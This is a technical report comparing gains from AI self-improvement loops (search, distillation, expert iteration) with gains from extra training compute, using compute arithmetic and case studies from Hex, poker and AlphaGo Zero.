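# Comparing gains from AI self-improvement loops with gains from training compute

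## How a capability gain can be priced in training compute

Developers can make an artificial intelligence (AI) system more capable in two broad ways. They can train it with more computing power, or "compute", which in practice means a larger model, more data or both. Or they can get more out of an existing model by letting it search through many possible answers, running it inside software that gives it tools and memory, or training it further on the best of its own work. A self-improvement loop repeats such steps so that each version of the system helps to produce the next. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go in 2017 through a loop of this kind. Researchers have since built others around language models and agents that edit their own code.

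The gains from these loops are hard to compare, since a Go rating, a percentage on a mathematics test and a count of repaired software bugs have no common scale. Training compute can supply one because the capabilities of AI models rise fairly predictably with it. Any gain can then be measured by the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Training compute also matters in law. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that parts of the European Union's AI Act apply only to models above a set amount of training compute, and that a technique that substitutes for extra training may leave a model below that threshold.

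### Counting operations

Compute is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that processes and generates text in short fragments called tokens. Training starts with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. Post-training is all later training, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Inference is running the trained model, for example to answer a user or generate training data for another model.

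Two approximations cover most of the arithmetic. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and generating one token takes about 2N FLOP. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses both to plan training and inference together. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the token passes forward through the network. Training also needs a backward pass to compute how to adjust each parameter. This takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, according to *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Each token therefore takes about three times as much compute in training as at inference.

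Training a model with 100 billion parameters (N = 10^11) on 15 trillion tokens (D = 1.5 × 10^13) takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The model uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. If the developer has the model write 100 such answers to every question and keeps the best, each question takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and it takes about 45 million questions to use as much compute as the training run did. Even an enormous amount of inference on one hard problem is therefore small compared with training, but the total inference for a popular service is not.

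Both formulas are rough. The compute per token rises above 2N when a lot of text comes before the token. Some models also send each token through only part of the network, and for these N should count only the active parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for any one token.

The same training compute, 6ND, can train a large model on little data or a small one on a lot, and the results differ. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best split, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla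 did better on a large range of tests. A model is "compute-optimal" when no other split of its training compute would have given better performance. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

The Chinchilla rule ignores the compute needed to run the model. Roberts and colleagues added a fixed allowance for inference. An allowance of 140 billion FLOP for each token position in an answer would cover one attempt at a problem by a model with 70 billion parameters, or ten by a model with 7 billion. Their fits to 106 models, none above 901 million parameters, implied that models should be much smaller and trained on much more data than the rule prescribes, which developers call overtraining. The model in the worked example is also overtrained, with 150 tokens per parameter.

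### Trading training for inference

If more inference can raise a score, the same score can come from many combinations of training and inference compute. An equal-performance curve is the set of all those combinations. Its slope, on logarithmic scales, gives the exchange rate: how many orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) of inference compute replace one OOM of training compute. In Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* the relation takes the form

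f(T, I) = f(T/x, I·x^c)

where f is the system's output, T is training compute, I is inference compute, x is any factor and c is the exchange rate. At c = 1, a developer who cuts training tenfold has to spend ten times as much on inference to stay level. At c = 1.4 the multiple is 25. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

The rate varies with the technique. Epoch AI reproduces figures from a 2023 survey by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, in which overtraining could save at most 0.7 OOMs of inference for 1.2 OOMs of extra training, a rate of about 0.6. The rate was about 2 for repeated sampling when answers were easy to check.

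Newer models give a similar figure. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared groups of top-scoring models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 0.70, one group needed about 111,300 inference tokens, and a group with ten times less training compute needed 1.6 million. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 OOMs, but the two counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is 1.16 OOMs. This difference is also in tokens, not FLOP. If the models with less training were smaller, they used less compute per token, and the difference in FLOP was even smaller. The groups also mixed models from different developers, so the comparison does not isolate training compute.

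Training compute and inference compute can replace each other only within limits. Ruiloba Portilla's equal-performance curves are roughly L-shaped, with substitution possible along the bend but not along the arms, where performance reaches a plateau and more compute of one kind no longer improves it. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, inference reached a plateau in every half-year of model releases, although the number of tokens models could use before that point generally grew. An exchange rate measured over one order of magnitude is therefore poor evidence about what happens over four. Ord adds that pushing past a plateau takes substantial research and engineering, which the curve doesn't include.

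### Compute-equivalent gain

Some improvements have little to do with either axis. A model with a calculator does better at sums, and the calculator uses almost no compute. For such cases Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement. The calculation has four steps:

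1. Train a model compute-optimally with an amount of compute C, and measure its performance p without the technique.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model with the same training compute and the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that would reach p* without the technique, again with compute-optimal training.
4. Divide. The CEG is C′/C.

Davidson and colleagues worked only from published results, looking for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it. One case was Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so the CEG on those tests was above 20. On question answering, it beat a different model with about 7 times its training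 compute, so the CEG was above 7. On translation, it showed no significant improvement even with a translation tool, so the CEG was about 1.

Most of the surveyed techniques had CEGs above 5, and some had CEGs above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, while the increase in inference compute ranged from none to about a hundredfold. The method has held up better than these estimates, which describe older models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The techniques have since become routine parts of post-training, so a current model already has many of these gains built in.

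The paper gives several reasons for caution that apply to any CEG. The gains are often narrow, whereas more pretraining tends to help with nearly everything. A CEG of 20 on arithmetic, for example, does not make a model as useful as one trained with 20 times the compute. Published comparisons may also overstate a technique's benefit, since researchers choose their own tests and are more likely to report a larger baseline model when their method beats it.

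Many of the figures are lower bounds. If a small model with a technique beats a model with 20 times its training compute, the true CEG could be 21 or 2,000. Researchers can get a point estimate instead by fitting a line through the scores of several plain models and finding where it reaches p*, but the estimate can be extreme. For PaLM after fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text, direct comparison on a hard mathematics test gave a CEG above 67, while a fitted line gave 1,700. Davidson and colleagues thought some of their fitted values were implausibly high.

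A CEG also depends on the family of models that serves as the baseline. Using the PaLM models, Davidson and colleagues estimated a CEG of about 9 on a set of school mathematics problems for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. But the largest PaLM had been trained on too little data for its size, so extra compute had improved that family less than it should have, which made the prompting look better by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the exercise with another developer's models and a different set of tests, seven of eight values fell between 1.2 and 2, partly because the tests involved less mathematics. The eighth was 0.05, which would imply that prompting did harm, even though it raised the larger model's score on that test by more than ten percentage points. The value was so low because, without prompting, the larger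 model had scored below the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped the wrong way.

Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is not a useful measure when extra training does not improve performance on a task. Any technique that helps then has an unbounded CEG, which reflects the weakness of the baseline. This problem arises with many agents, because a language model on its own cannot browse the web or run code. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing agent designs with each other instead.

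A CEG needs a stated scale as well as a stated test, because the gain may vary with the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single number with a function f(C), such that a new method using compute C/f(C) matches an old method using C. This function measures how much less compute the improved system needs, while Davidson and colleagues estimate how much more the plain one needs. The two results agree only if the gain is the same at every scale. Epoch AI reports from the *Origin* work that the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly distinguishes compute-independent advances, which help about equally at small and large scale, from compute-dependent ones, whose benefit appears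 only as compute grows.

One also cannot simply multiply CEGs. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining techniques aimed at the same task gives diminishing returns, though they had too little data to measure the effect. Five rounds of a self-improvement loop that would each give a CEG of 2 from a fresh start may therefore give a combined CEG of less than 32.

### The price of a gain

A CEG measures the benefit and leaves out the cost. To set one against the other, the later sections use a price ratio:

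price ratio = (generation cost + training cost) / ((CEG − 1) × original training compute)

The price ratio is the compute that a technique uses, both to generate data and to train on it, divided by the additional training compute that would produce the same gain. It is specific to this report, not an established measure. A ratio below 1 means the technique takes less compute than getting the same gain from more training. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to improve a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train, and the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 3. Matching that gain would mean tripling the training compute, which takes another 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the price ratio is 10^24 / (2 × 10^25) = 0.05.

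Some of the older cases have far lower price ratios. Toolformer's fine-tuning used about 0.1% of its original training compute, which with a CEG of 20 gives a ratio of about 0.00005. Training on the cleaned scientific text used about 10% as much compute as PaLM's pretraining, and its CEG on easier science and mathematics tests was about 5, for a ratio of 0.025. Where the CEG is only a lower bound, the price ratio is an upper bound. Where the CEG is 1, as for Toolformer on translation, the ratio is undefined because the extra compute produced no gain.

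The denominator slightly favours ordinary training because it assumes that the developer can extend the original run, when a larger model often has to be trained from scratch. In the example above, that would take the full 3 × 10^25 FLOP and lower the ratio to 0.033. The larger model would also need about 1.7 times as much compute to run if parameters and data grew together. The numerator, however, omits human work, failed attempts and the earlier training of any other model that supplied the data. Human work can account for most of the cost. Davidson and colleagues describe one technique whose fine-tuning took about 0.001% of pretraining compute but which relied on people's judgements of 800,000 reasoning steps. At five seconds each, those judgements would take more than a thousand hours.

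A technique with a ratio above 1 can still be worth using. Ord argues that developers have run short of high-quality text, and a developer without enough good data cannot get the same gain from the usual amount of pretraining compute.

### Paying once and paying at every use

The price ratio suits improvements that require compute only once. In distillation, the main example, a model learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger model, or of a model aided by search, and keeps the improvement in its parameters. Search alone doesn't change a model's parameters, so a model that considers a hundred answers to one question has to consider a hundred again for the next. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) contrasts training costs, which a developer can spread over more and more users, with inference costs, which recur with each use.

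Which purchase is cheaper depends on how much people use the model. Ord writes the total compute of a system over its lifetime as

C ≈ ND + C(post-training) + dNI

where d is the number of questions the model answers and I is the number of tokens in each answer. Ord leaves out the coefficients 6 and 2 for simplicity. For a model at the level of GPT-4, with 10^12 parameters, 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, deployment then overtakes pretraining after 10^10 answers. With the coefficients restored, the crossing comes when the model has generated three times as many tokens as it trained on, or after 3 × 10^10 answers. Ord understands that commercial frontier systems usually pass this point.

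Increasing training compute raises the compute needed for deployment by less than increasing tokens per answer by the same factor. Compute-optimal training with ten times as much compute uses about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much data, and the extra parameters make every later answer take about 3.2 times as much compute. Generating ten times as many tokens per answer multiplies deployment compute by ten, with no change in training compute.

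Take the 100-billion-parameter model again, with its 10,000-token answers, and suppose that ten times the tokens per answer would improve it as much as ten times the training. Suppose too that for 10^24 FLOP the developer could distil the whole of that improvement into the existing model. That is generous, since the distilled model usually falls somewhat short of the model with search. The lifetime totals, in units of 10^24 FLOP, are:

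| Answers over the model's lifetime | Ten times the tokens per answer | Ten times the training | One distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9.2 | 90 | 10 |
| 1 billion | 29 | 96 | 12 |
| 100 billion | 2,009 | 722 | 210 |

Longer answers take the least total compute when the model produces few answers. Above about 56 million answers, distillation takes less compute than longer answers do, and above about 5.9 billion, so does a tenfold larger training run. The last figure assumes that matching the larger run takes ten times the tokens. If it took 25 times, the figure would fall to about 1.8 billion.

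A developer who can forecast demand can look for the split between training and inference that uses the least total compute. Epoch AI shows that at an exchange rate of c, total compute is lowest when training gets c times as much as inference, so at c = 1 the two should be equal. At that rate, a developer who uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could switch to 10 units for each and serve the same answers with about a fifth of the total compute. This holds only in the range where training and inference compute can still be traded for each other.

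The cost of inference is falling. In February 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In August Ruiloba Portilla calculated a median decline of 73 times a year in the cost of running one group of benchmarks, though the estimates varied greatly by score level. Part of the decline comes from distillation, in which smaller models learn to imitate the reasoning of larger ones. So a gain that is at first too expensive to use widely may soon become affordable.

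A self-improvement loop needs each round to begin where the previous one ended. Search alone can't do this because it doesn't change the model's parameters. After three successive tenfold increases in search, each answer takes a thousand times as much compute, and performance may plateau before the third increase. If the developer instead distils the result into the model after each increase, the next round of search starts from a better model, and the compute needed for an answer without search stays the same. Ord describes the loop as boosting the model with extra inference, training a new model to match the boosted performance without that inference, and repeating.

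A gain can also be stored outside the model's parameters. An agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory or repeated attempts, and save the new version for the next round to build on. The compute used to find a better scaffold is spent once, as with distillation. But if the new scaffold calls the model more often, every later task also uses more compute, and a full account has to include both amounts.

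Ord lists several ways in which repeated boosting and distillation of language models could still stall: the gains might level off after a few rounds, each round might need a larger model than the last, each round might take too long, or too many rounds might be needed.

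## Search against training in the board game Hex

A loop of this kind starts with a boost from extra inference. Board games are the easiest place to measure how much training this boost can replace, because the rules are exact, every result is certain and a small network can reach perfect play within hours. Jones (2021) measured it for Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*.

### Rules, ratings and search

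In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so a researcher can make the game harder by changing only the board size. The game is complex despite its simple rules, and computers overtook people on large boards only in 2020.

Jones rated players on the Elo scale, which also ranks human chess players. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score against B is

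1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Only differences between ratings matter, and the scale needs a fixed point. Jones set perfect play at zero, using an existing program called MoHex that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Weaker players have negative ratings.

The players followed the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns a game entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then improves on the network's first choice. It follows the moves that seem best so far until it reaches a new position, runs the network on that position, and uses the result to revise the estimates for the moves that led there. Each position in the tree is a node, and with a tree of one node the program plays by the network's first output.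 AlphaZero also trains its network on the search's choices.

### What more training achieves

Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones also saved copies during training, for a total of 2,800 snapshots. Each pair of opponents played 1,024 matches, with a 64-node search for every move, as in training. The project took about 600 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards.

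For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating that any snapshot reached with a given amount of training compute. The curve starts flat at the level of random play, rises in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattens again at perfect play. On the rising part, the fitted line is

Elo ≈ 510 × log10(C) − 430b − 4,400

where C is training compute in FLOP and b is the width of the board. One more OOM of training is therefore worth about 500 Elo, enough to win about 95% of games against the less-trained player. Each step up in board size takes away 430 Elo. Winning that back takes 430/510 = 0.84 OOMs, so the compute needed for perfect play rises sevenfold with each step. On the 9×9 board it comes to about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, which is less than one 500-millionth of the compute for the 100-billion-parameter language model in the earlier example.

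Elo ratings can mislead when player A tends to beat player B and B tends to beat player C, but A does not beat C. As a check, Jones rated every snapshot against a single top player. The results were noisier but had the same form, with a slope of 600 Elo per order of magnitude.

Jones noticed that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time, and compared this to a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws 2n numbers and the other draws n, each of the 3n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability 2/3. Jones suggested that Hex may work in a similar way, with twice the compute giving a player twice as many strategies to draw from, and the game going to the player who draws the best one. Jones treated the match as a coincidence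 until someone had tested other games.

### The exchange rate

To measure how far search could replace training, Jones retested snapshots trained on the 9×9 board using search trees of 1 to 512 nodes, giving each snapshot a rating at each tree size. For any target rating, Jones could then find the least inference compute needed at each level of training. The resulting equal-performance curves were close to straight lines on logarithmic scales. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the inference compute needed for the same rating by a factor of about 15.

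One OOM of training is equivalent to about 1.18 OOMs of search, since log10(15) ≈ 1.18. This is close to the ratio of around 1 that Epoch AI uses for language models. An OOM of search is therefore worth about 500/1.18 ≈ 425 Elo, slightly less than an OOM of training.

The rate compares multiples of compute, but the absolute amounts are very different. Jones found that a network with 500,000 parameters was large enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board. A network of that size needs about 500,000 FLOP to evaluate a position, so going from 30 nodes to 450 adds 420 evaluations, or 2.1 × 10^8 FLOP, to each move. Going from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP of training adds 9 × 10^15 FLOP. If the two changes give the same improvement, the larger search uses less total compute until the program has played about 43 million moves. A player makes at most 41 moves in a 9×9 game, so that is at least a million games.

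Jones had expected a given improvement in play to take much less inference compute than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. On reflection, Jones's explanation was that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play over the whole distribution of positions. Jones did not test this explanation.

The exchange rate applies only over a limited range. A tree cannot have fewer than one node, so once a network reaches the target rating without any search, further training has no search left to replace. As the tree grows, each snapshot's rating follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off. The tests covered 2.7 OOMs of search for any one network. Even if the exchange rate had held over that whole range, the largest search would have replaced only 2.3 OOMs of training, a factor of about 200.

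The S-shape also means that search does little for a network that has barely learned the game. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built poker programs, made a similar point about language models in the Latent Space interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said that a model needs a certain level of capability before extra thinking helps, and that it would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

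Hex is also unusually well suited to search, because the program knows exactly which position follows from each move and the rules determine who has won. A language model searching for a good essay or business plan has neither advantage. The figure of 15 comes from one board size and one version of tree search, which Jones had modified to work with far fewer nodes than usual. A less efficient search could give a different rate.

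### Other board games

Later studies have mostly tested the training half of Jones's result. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five tokens and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. Ratings again rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, up to the level of perfect play, but the slope was about 220 Elo per OOM in both games, much lower than in Hex.

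| | Elo per OOM of training | Wins with 2 times the compute | Wins with 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 70% | 95% |
| Toy game | 400 | 67% | 91% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% | 78% |

The toy game is thus only a rough match for Hex and a poor one for the other two. Neumann and Gros did not know why the slopes differ. They suggest the cause could be the games or the networks, since Jones varied the networks' depth and width, while Neumann and Gros varied only the width.

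A lower slope reduces the exchange rate, which is roughly the Elo gained per OOM of training divided by the Elo gained per OOM of search. If search added as much Elo per OOM in Connect Four as in Hex, the rate in Connect Four would be about 220/425, or 0.5, and a tenfold larger search would replace almost a hundredfold more training. This is only an illustration, because Neumann and Gros did not measure the value of search. Other work suggests that making the search larger may stop helping early in Connect Four. *AlphaViT* (2024) tested a tree search on a large Connect Four board with between 10 and 6,400 simulated lines of play per move. Ratings rose substantially up to 1,600 simulations, but were no higher at 3,200 and only about 30 Elo higher at 6,400.

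*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that in Go on a 9×9 board, more search at play time made players stronger even when their networks were trained with a different method from AlphaZero's. The benefit is therefore less likely to depend on one training method, but the comparison doesn't show how much extra training would have produced the same gain.

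In AlphaZero-style systems, most training compute goes on running the network to produce practice games. Neumann and Gros counted about 2,000 forward passes for each backward pass, and left the backward passes out of their totals. The exchange rate therefore compares search during practice with search during play.

More training compute can make a player worse if it goes into a larger network. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, kept search fixed at 300 steps per move and varied the size of the network. In checkers and in Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, strength rose with size and then fell. The Oware players had not reached perfect play, since others trained with different settings achieved higher ratings. Neumann and Gros attribute the fall to the games' final positions, which appear often in training because many lines of play lead to a fairly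 small set of them. The larger networks became better at those positions, where little was at stake, and worse at the early positions that matter more. An equal-performance curve for such a game would bend back on itself, and no compute-equivalent gain could be calculated from networks past the peak.

### Poker

Brown gave a much larger figure for the value of search, this time in poker, in an October 2024 talk, *AI Won't Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*. VentureBeat reported Brown as saying that letting the program think for 20 seconds per hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Read literally, that would mean 10^10 times the compute, but according to VoiceTube's transcript, Brown then repeated the claim as a single factor of 100,000 for the model and its training together. Brown also mentioned a 2021 paper on games, evidently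 Jones's, and rounded its result to say that ten times the thinking matched ten times the training.

The likely source is Brown and Sandholm (2017), *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, which Brown cites under the heading "Scaling in a medium-sized poker game" in lecture slides for a Stanford course, *RL for LLMs* (2026). Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, so poker programs of the time computed a strategy for a simplified game that treated similar hands as identical. Each group of hands is called a bucket, and a "larger model" in this paper is one with more buckets, not a larger neural network. Without search, the program looks up its move in this stored strategy. With search, it computes a new, more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand once it sees the shared cards.

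Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability, which is how much a strategy loses to the best possible opponent compared with perfect play. The unit is a thousandth of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, and lower is better. They used cut-down versions of the game, named after the stage at which the search begins: the flop, when the first three shared cards appear, or the turn, when the fourth does. With the method that did best overall, the results were:

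| Game | 200 buckets, no search | 200 buckets, with search | Most buckets tested, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Flop Hold'em | 88.7 | 9.6 | 9.1 (30,000 buckets) |
| Large Flop Hold'em | 283.7 | 49.1 | 41.4 (30,000 buckets) |
| Turn Hold'em | 684.6 | 113.3 | 345.5 (20,000 buckets) |

In the two flop games, search with 200 buckets did nearly as well as a stored strategy with 150 times as many buckets. Based on interpolation between the measured sizes, adding search was equivalent to using about 140 times as many buckets in the small game and 110 times as many in the large one.

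In the turn game, search beat everything the researchers tried without it, so the number of buckets needed to match it has to be extrapolated. Using 100 times as many buckets roughly halved exploitability, while search cut it by a factor of six. If every further hundredfold increase also halved exploitability, matching search would take about 180,000 times as many buckets. This is close enough to 100,000 to suggest that Brown's figure came from a similar calculation, although the paper's results don't include that figure.

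The extrapolation runs more than three orders of magnitude past the largest strategy tested, and the factor depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If each tenfold increase in buckets instead lowered exploitability by the same number of points, the factor would be about 2,300. The 180,000 figure also seems too high. It would mean 36 million buckets, when the turn game has only about 55 million distinct card situations for each sequence of bets. With a bucket for every situation, the program would be solving the real game and its exploitability should be close to zero, but the halving rule still predicts more than 100. The true curve must therefore fall faster at some point, and a strategy with fewer than 36 million buckets would match the search.

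These experiments therefore support a factor of 100 or more in the number of buckets, while the figure of 100,000 is a guess about sizes nobody tried. Neither is an exchange rate like Jones's, because the experiments compared play with and without search but did not vary the amount of search. The researchers also did not report how much compute the larger strategies took to train. The baseline was weak in a way that favours search, because sorting tens of millions of situations into 200 buckets discards a lot of information about the cards, which the search could restore. A Hex network, by contrast, receives the whole board as input.

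Search still gave a large benefit for the compute it used in poker. Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus, which searched from the turn onwards, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017. Two years earlier, a program that acted almost instantly had lost to a similar team. Libratus took about 3 million core hours to train and ran on 1,200 cores, according to Brown's thesis slides, *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*. Even if those cores ran nonstop for the 20-day match, they would have used 576,000 core hours, less than a fifth of the training total.

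## AlphaGo Zero: turning search into training data

In Hex and poker, a search improved only the move being chosen. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, the forerunner of AlphaZero, trained its network on the results of its own searches, so that they also improved later play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes this loop in enough detail to follow each step and estimate where the compute went.

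In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. They capture stones by surrounding them, and at the end each player scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround. The second player typically receives 7.5 extra points, and the half point rules out a draw.

### One round of the loop

Like AlphaZero's, AlphaGo Zero's network outputs move probabilities and an estimate of who will win, called the value. The parameters start out random, and so does the play. The program then repeats five steps:

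1. For every move of a game against itself, it runs 1,600 simulations, each of which adds a position to the search tree and runs the network on it once.
2. It picks a move according to how often the simulations tried each option.
3. When the game ends, it stores every position along with the share of tries each move received and the eventual winner.
4. It trains the network on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games.
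5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next games, in batches of 25,000.

The simulations in step 1 choose the move with the highest sum Q + U at each position. Q is the average value of the positions already examined beyond that move, and

U = c × P × √(tries of all moves) / (1 + tries of this move)

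where P is the network's probability for the move and c is a constant. U is large for moves that the network favours and the search has rarely tried. The search therefore starts from the network's preferences and shifts towards whatever turns out well. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to their tries, and after that it always plays the most-tried move. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities for the current position, so that any move has a chance of being tried.

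Step 4 adjusts the parameters to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, v is the network's value, π(a) is the share of tries the search gave to move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for it. The first term pulls the value towards the real result, and the second pulls the probabilities towards the search's choices. Training thus moves a result that took 1,600 network evaluations into a network that produces its first choice in one. The next search starts from that better first choice.

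### Expert iteration and amplification

A few months before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) described the same kind of loop, developed independently and called expert iteration. The expert is a slow, strong tree search, and the apprentice is a network that learns to imitate it. The improved apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger.

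They measured both halves of a round in experiments on 9×9 Hex. An apprentice network trained in stages on 400,000 expert moves won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, which used 10,000 simulations per move. They then used the network to guide the search. This doubled the time per move, and the guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games, a lead of about 600 Elo. With twice as many simulations instead, the plain search beat its original version in only 56% of games, a lead of about 42 Elo. Even if every further doubling had added as much, the plain search would have needed about 14 doublings, or more than 16,000 times the simulations, to gain 600 Elo.

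Anthony and colleagues also identified two limits on the gain in each round. The first is how far the search improves on the current network, since the new network can be at most about as good as the search it learns from. The second is how closely the new network can match the search.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the same pattern in more general terms in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). Amplification gets better results from a model by calling it many times, as AlphaGo Zero's tree search does, and distillation trains the model to match those results without the extra calls. Christiano noted that the search improves as the network does, so the network's training target keeps improving too. He was interested in safety, because if some way of amplifying a model preserved its good intentions, a developer could repeat the loop and get a powerful system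 that still had them.

### What the loop achieved

Silver and colleagues ran the loop twice from scratch, the second time with a larger network:

| | Three-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the main body of the network | 39 | 79 |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Batches of 25,000 games | 196 | 1,160 |
| Positions used in training, counting repeats | 1.4 billion | 6.3 billion |

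Some later accounts confuse the three-day run with the 40-day run. Ord gives 4.9 million games for the 40-day run, but that figure belongs to the three-day run. Ord also calculates 1,960 rounds from it, but 4.9 million games at 25,000 per round is 196 rounds.

After 36 hours, the smaller version outperformed AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for months before beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. The larger version reached 5,185 Elo when searching for five seconds per move, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee.

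Without search, the larger version's network chose each move from a single evaluation and scored 3,055. That was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which had used search on 176 graphics processors (GPUs) to beat the European champion two years earlier, in 2015. At that gap, the network alone would be expected to win about 37% of games against AlphaGo Fan.

Search still added 2,130 Elo points to the finished network. The program ran about 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, so five seconds of search allowed perhaps 10,000 to 20,000. That works out to about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in search, not far from the 425 that Jones's exchange rate implies for Hex.

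Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human players. It predicted professional moves more accurately than the self-trained network did (54% against 49%), but the self-trained player was beating it within a day. More training on human games might never have closed the gap in playing strength, since a network that imitates people perfectly plays only as well as they do. The compute-equivalent gain over that baseline could therefore be unbounded.

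### Most of the training compute was inference

We can estimate the compute from the network's design. A typical layer has 256 × 256 × 9 ≈ 590,000 parameters and applies each one at all 361 intersections, so it takes 2 × 590,000 × 361 ≈ 4.3 × 10^8 FLOP. The smaller network has 38 such layers and needs about 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP per position, while the larger one has 78 and needs about 3.3 × 10^10.

Silver and colleagues do not give an average game length. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo on a sabbatical, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Eric Jang*, May 2026) that games played to the end under computer scoring average 250 to 300 moves. AlphaGo Zero resigned hopeless positions in 90% of its practice games, which shortened them, so 200 moves is a reasonable guess.

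With that guess, the three-day run took 4.9 million × 200 × 1,600 ≈ 1.6 × 10^12 network evaluations to produce its games. Training used 1.4 × 10^9 positions. Each takes as much compute as three evaluations because of the backward pass, for a total of 4.3 × 10^9. Producing the data therefore took about 365 times as much compute as learning from it. The tests in step 5 can be counted in the same way, assuming that every saved network played its 400 games:

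| Compute in FLOP | Three-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 2.5 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Test games | 1.5 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Updating the network | 7.0 × 10^19 | 6.3 × 10^20 |
| Updates as a share of the total | 0.3% | 0.2% |

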